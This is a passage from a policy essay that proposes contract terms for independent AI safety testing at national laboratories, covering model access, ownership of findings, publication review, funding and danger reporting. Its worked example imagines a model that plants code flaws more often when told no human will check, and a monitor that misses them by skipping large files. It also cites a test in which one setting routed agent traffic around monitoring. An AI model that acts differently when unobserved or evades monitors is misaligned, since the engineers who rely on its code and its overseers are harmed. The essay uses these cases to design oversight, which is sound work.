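NERSC's free user agreement could give the government rights in the developer's weights, so it needs a change that excludes anything the laboratory holds under a master agreement. DOE would have to approve this change, preferably once for all 17 laboratories.

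Both contracts should be public, apart from annexes that describe secrets. NIST hasn't published CAISI's agreements, and private access programs can be just as opaque. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares the programs that a group of African AI projects used, and lists the publication terms of one, Cohere For AI's research grants, as "not disclosed". Researchers should be able to read such terms before they apply.

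### What the developer provides

**When access begins.** The master agreement should cover models that are never released, which the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 does not. The developer should have 30 days to deliver a copy of a model, starting from the earliest of four events: the model passes an agreed capability score, employees outside the team that built it begin using it, it causes a serious incident, or the developer schedules a release.

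*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar triggers, such as a major increase in capability, new tools for the company's agents or a failed safety control. It also notes that many triggers are visible only inside the company. A senior employee should therefore certify every three months that the developer has reported every qualifying model. A false certificate would breach the contract, although outsiders might never find out that it was false.

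**What researchers can do with the model.** By default, an approved team can run the model without safeguards, see its output probabilities, fine-tune it and read its activations. The copy at the laboratory stays fixed throughout the project. Having this copy avoids several problems with remote access that *Frontier AI Auditing* lists: providers swap in weaker models when their servers are busy, update a model during a test, or tightly limit queries. Training data would stay with the developer, where researchers could examine samples.

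No annex can list every kind of access a team might need. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. The master agreement should adopt this rule and require the published report to list refusals.

**What the developer keeps.** Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *LBNL Model CRADA* (2018) defines background intellectual property as the items the parties list in an annex. The same method suits an AI model. The annex would list the weights, source code, training methods and the design of any safeguards. It would also label them proprietary information, because DOE's definition of intellectual property excludes trade secrets. The developer could add items when it delivers a new model, but could not add an item after a team has reported a finding about it.

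The developer would also deposit a sealed list of flaws it already knows about, which the two sides could open if they later disagreed about who had discovered one.

### Computing and money

Under a workable agreement, the laboratory reserves a fixed number of computing hours each year for safety projects, much as the British government promised its AI safety institute priority on public supercomputers. A panel of outside scientists, including AI researchers, accepts proposals all year and decides on each within three weeks. The developer may object to an applicant's conflict of interest, such as a team member who works for a competitor, but it has no say over the research question.

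The proposed contract should also let the panel extend a project without the developer's agreement if the work turns up something unexpected. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face breach, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, they stayed six because OpenAI agreed to extra time.

Each developer would pay a fixed annual fee into a shared fund before anyone knows the research results. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes such a fund, with independent managers and entry requirements such as experience in red-teaming and strong internal security. Independent management reduces the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool money. The fund would pay for the researchers' time, and public money would pay for the computing, so a developer that stopped paying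 couldn't shut down the whole program.

A rule against tying evaluators' pay to their results should be easy to agree on, since Anthropic has proposed one. *Politico* obtained a confidential bill that the company had drafted for Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, but not on terms "contingent on the evaluations' results". The shared fund goes further, because evaluators wouldn't depend on one client for repeat work.

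### Findings, tests and publication

The CRADA statute leaves room to argue that a model's answers belong to the company that supplied the model. General language about intellectual property could make this worse, because contracts define the term differently. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, for example, counts data as intellectual property. The master agreement should therefore deal with findings separately, in words such as these:

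> **Findings.** "Findings" means all observations, measurements and conclusions that an Approved Project produces, including the Model's outputs and descriptions of its behavior. Findings belong to the Researchers. They are not the Developer's Proprietary Information, even though the Developer supplied the Model. The Developer consents to the disclosure of Findings under the Publication clause. The Developer keeps all rights in the items listed in Annex A.

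A partner can consent to disclosure in advance. The agreement needs that consent because nobody who settles a dispute under the contract can waive the statutory protection of the partner's trade secrets.

The researchers also own their test questions and code. The developer may not see unpublished questions or train a model on them. The standard CRADA in DOE (2019) gives the partner the option of an exclusive license to laboratory inventions. The master agreement should limit that license to the developer's testing of its own models.

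> **Publication.** The Researchers may publish all Findings. They shall send each draft to the Developer and the Laboratory 30 days before publication. Either may object in writing to a specific passage, but only because it discloses an item in Annex A or would materially help someone to attack a computer system or make a weapon. The objecting party shall supply evidence and propose replacement wording. After 30 days, the Researchers may publish any passage that nobody has objected to. The Referee shall decide any remaining objection within 14 days and remove no more than necessary. The published report shall state how many passages the Referee removed, why, and whether the removals affect any conclusion.

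The 30-day period matches DOE's model CRADA, and the contract database Law Insider lists three research agreements with the same period. A referee whose decisions are binding gives the developer more power than the right to comment that those agreements provide. This is probably a necessary concession to companies used to broader redaction rights, such as OpenAI's in the Hugging Face investigation.

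The parties choose the referee before the first project begins. A small panel with one engineer and one trade-secrets lawyer would work, provided neither owns shares in a developer. The shared fund pays the panel's members a fixed fee. The panel can't overrule a government decision to classify a finding, but the report would disclose that officials had withheld something.

A developer that claims the researchers made a mistake can have its reply printed beside the finding, but it can't have the passage removed on those grounds. The developer will sometimes be right. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that in a joint exercise by several countries' AI institutes, automated scorers disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of any automated grades before they circulate a draft.

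### Danger, dissent and early exit

The contract should require a researcher who discovers a serious danger to tell the developer within 24 hours of the discovery and CAISI within 72, without waiting for a 30-day review. Anthropic's draft bill also uses 72 hours, but counts from the end of the assessment. Under that rule, a danger discovered in the second week of a two-month project could go unreported to the government for more than six weeks.

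If the public is already using the model and the developer hasn't dealt with the danger within 14 days, the researchers may publish a short warning that names the model and the danger without explaining how to reproduce it. The referee would have three days to rule on any objection.

Researchers also need a safe harbor, in which the developer promises not to sue them or close their accounts for work within the approved project. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar protection from legal action and a statement that the contract leaves whistleblowing rights intact. The protection would end if someone copied the weights or attacked a system outside the project.

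The developer's own employees also need protection, given the dismissals at OpenAI. The master agreement should create a channel where employees can answer the outside team's questions, and it should authorize anything they say there in good faith. The developer loses some control over what its staff disclose, but the outside team must still keep the items in Annex A secret.

**Ending the agreement.** The master agreement should require 12 months' notice to terminate, instead of the 30 days in NETL's template, and let approved projects finish. The laboratory would keep its copy of the model for a year after publication so that a second team could repeat the work. If the laboratory suffered a security breach, the developer could suspend access immediately, but after 14 days the referee would decide whether to continue the suspension.

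### A case from application to publication

Suppose a developer has begun using a new trillion-parameter model internally to write software and hasn't decided whether to sell the model. Internal use triggers the master agreement, so the laboratory receives a copy of the model. A university team wants to know whether the model inserts flaws in code when the context suggests nobody will check, and whether further training stops this behavior. The team asks for 400 accelerators for 60 days, or 576,000 accelerator-hours.

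Full fine-tuning would take about 200 of the accelerators. The other 200 could run eight copies of the model, each handling 20 attempts at once. If an attempt takes eight hours, the team can make 480 a day, or 28,800 over the project.

The H100 is a widely used Nvidia accelerator with 80 GB of memory. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October rental price at $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and at a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. At these rates the project would cost $1.58 million or $2.03 million, before wages, storage and security. That is about a sixth to a fifth of CAISI's annual allocation.

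A national laboratory might have enough computing capacity for the project. On Oak Ridge's Lux, 400 accelerators fill 50 nodes, so using them for 60 days would take 72,000 node-hours, about 2% of the machine's expected annual total. Lux's chips also have much more memory than an H100, so the team could probably manage with fewer than 400. The laboratory would have to keep other users off those nodes to protect the model's weights.

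| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The team submits a public proposal and a confidential annex that names the model |
| 21 | The panel approves the project, and the laboratory finishes its nationality and export checks |
| 28 | The developer's time to report a conflict of interest runs out |
| 35 | The team records its questions and grading rules, then starts work |
| 95 | The machine time ends |
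| 125 | The team sends its draft to the developer and the laboratory |
| 155 | The 30-day review ends with objections to three passages |
| 169 | The referee decides |
| 170 | The team publishes |

DOE doesn't have to approve the project separately, because it has already approved the scope of the master agreement. The schedule is still optimistic. A foreign team member might wait much longer than three weeks for clearance, and the panel would have to work far faster than INCITE's reviewers do.

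Suppose the team splits half its attempts evenly between two prompts and spends the rest on versions it has retrained. The original model plants a flaw in 14 of 7,200 attempts (0.2%) when the prompt says there will be a human review, and in 216 of 7,200 (3%) when it says there won't be. The team notices the pattern on day 50 and warns the developer the next day, because the company's engineers are already relying on the model's code. CAISI learns of it by day 53, and the full report follows four months later.

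The developer first objects to the 3% figure, calling it confidential because customers might leave. The referee rejects this because the figure is a finding and lost sales aren't a ground for objection. The second passage explains that the company's monitoring software missed the flaws because it skipped files above a certain size. The referee keeps the explanation but removes the exact size, which would help an attacker. The third passage is a transcript that reveals the model's hidden instructions. Those instructions are in Annex A, so the referee replaces them with a one-sentence description.

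The published report keeps its main conclusion, but other researchers can't fully reproduce one of its examples. DOE's model CRADA would have let the developer mark the instructions as proprietary, but not change or remove the 3% figure. The developer could have removed all three passages under the terms OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation.

The second ruling has a precedent in METR's March 2026 test of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting could route an agent's traffic around the monitoring entirely. It published an explanation of the flaw, so a developer can evidently accept the publication of some detail about why a safeguard failed.

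### Why would a developer sign?

METR's visit also shows how a developer can benefit. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also acknowledges that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and supply missing expertise. A good result from a team the developer didn't choose would be especially persuasive to customers.

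Developers are also under pressure to find outside assessors. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A laboratory agreement could give these auditors evidence that didn't come from the companies, but it wouldn't replace the auditors.

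Federal agencies could encourage developers to sign a master agreement by giving preference to signatories' models when making purchases. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were proposing ideas to ensure that federal contracts continued. Companies that sell little to the government would have less reason to sign, and critics could reasonably say that the agreement was no longer voluntary.

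The developer must weigh all this against the risk to its secrets and reputation. Charnock and colleagues add that once a company shares internal documents, a court may be able to compel their disclosure. Developers also know that they lose little at present by refusing. The terms above would probably appeal most to a company that believes its models are safer than its rivals', which is a problem because the public most needs to learn about the companies that don't believe this.

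### Where the design could fail

**Developers may refuse.** If they do, the laboratory can start with downloadable models and older closed ones. This would let the panel and the referee build a record that a hesitant company could inspect. But findings about an old model are weak evidence about the newest one, and the program might never progress beyond old models. The laboratory should publish the names of developers that have signed, so that the others have to explain why they have not.

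**A model may be obsolete before the parties agree on terms.** Negotiations took Intel's consortium four months. A master agreement lets the parties settle terms before any particular model is under discussion. DOE's earlier CRADA order let a laboratory reuse the department's approval of a "master scope of work" for later agreements, and the 2026 order keeps a version of this shortcut. A master agreement also requires the developer to accept terms for models whose dangers nobody can foresee, so the developer will probably ask for broader exceptions than it would for a single model.

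Even with everything signed, the case above takes nearly six months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The early warning reduces the harm, and results about how training removes a bad behavior may carry over to the next model, but this design is too slow for judging whether a launch next month is safe.

**Developers could use secrecy claims to suppress findings.** A developer might list "all model behavior" in Annex A or object to every page. The laboratory should reject an annex that includes model behavior, and an objection should lapse if the developer doesn't support it. Similarly, under the research contract of USCAR, a partnership of American carmakers, DOE can ignore a secrecy marking if the contractor doesn't answer a written inquiry within 60 days or can't justify the marking. An AI contract would need a much shorter limit, perhaps seven days.

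Some mistakes will do serious harm. If the referee wrongly releases a trade secret, the disclosure to competitors cannot be undone. A disputed passage therefore stays out of the report until the referee has decided, even though this lets the developer delay its publication by up to two extra weeks.

**The laboratory may come under the influence of developers or politicians.** An outside panel and a shared fund protect the choice of projects, but someone has to appoint the panel. CAISI is a poor candidate while its leadership is unstable. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press article at ABC News. A scientific body outside the government, such as the National Academies, could appoint members for fixed terms, though voters would then have less control over how the laboratory uses public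 computing time.

The laboratory should also publish the titles of rejected projects and the panel's reasons for rejecting them. A second laboratory with its own copy of the model would be a stronger check, because it could repeat a disputed test under different managers. But a second copy would also increase the risk of theft, so it may be worthwhile only for the most serious findings.

### What a contract can't do

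A contract binds only those who sign it, and a developer may decide it would rather pay damages than face an embarrassing report. A court would struggle to put a value on a study that never took place. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They want independent audits to be mandatory.

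Illinois's SB 315 already requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to Charnock and colleagues. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table also includes Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Power to stop a model |
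|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before every release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The government can act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

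The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three congressional bills with sponsors from both parties. It would require tests before a model's internal use as well as before its release, which no voluntary scheme can guarantee. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the bill in November, and it is still a discussion draft.

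But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, regular testing would begin around September 2028. A laboratory and a willing developer could sign a contract much sooner, and the first few projects would show legislators which terms work.

A statute could also require every developer to provide access, protect employees who talk to evaluators, and fund the computing for several years, none of which the two contracts do. But providing for testing by government staff or verification organizations wouldn't give university teams the right to study their own questions and publish the answers. Congress would have to add that right, and could do so by copying the findings and publication clauses.

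### Evaluators at the company instead

Charnock and colleagues propose the most developed alternative. Evaluators would work continuously inside the developer, with access similar to that of employees doing comparable work, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if the board failed to act.

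That arrangement can reveal problems that a laboratory can't find. METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring system, not in the model, so a team with only a copy of Claude's weights would have missed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly covers the whole company, including its security and internal decisions.

The laboratory design is better suited to long experiments that need many accelerators, and to researchers who don't want to depend on the developer's machines. It also lets any university that can convince the panel choose what to study, whereas an embedded team is small and has to set its own priorities. Charnock et al. suggest that embedded evaluators have colleagues from outside the company review their findings, to help them stay independent.

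The two designs need many of the same terms, including access to internal models, a narrow redaction right and a safe harbor. A developer could cover both designs in one master agreement. Embedded evaluators could then confirm that the developer had reported every qualifying model, which the laboratory cannot check itself.
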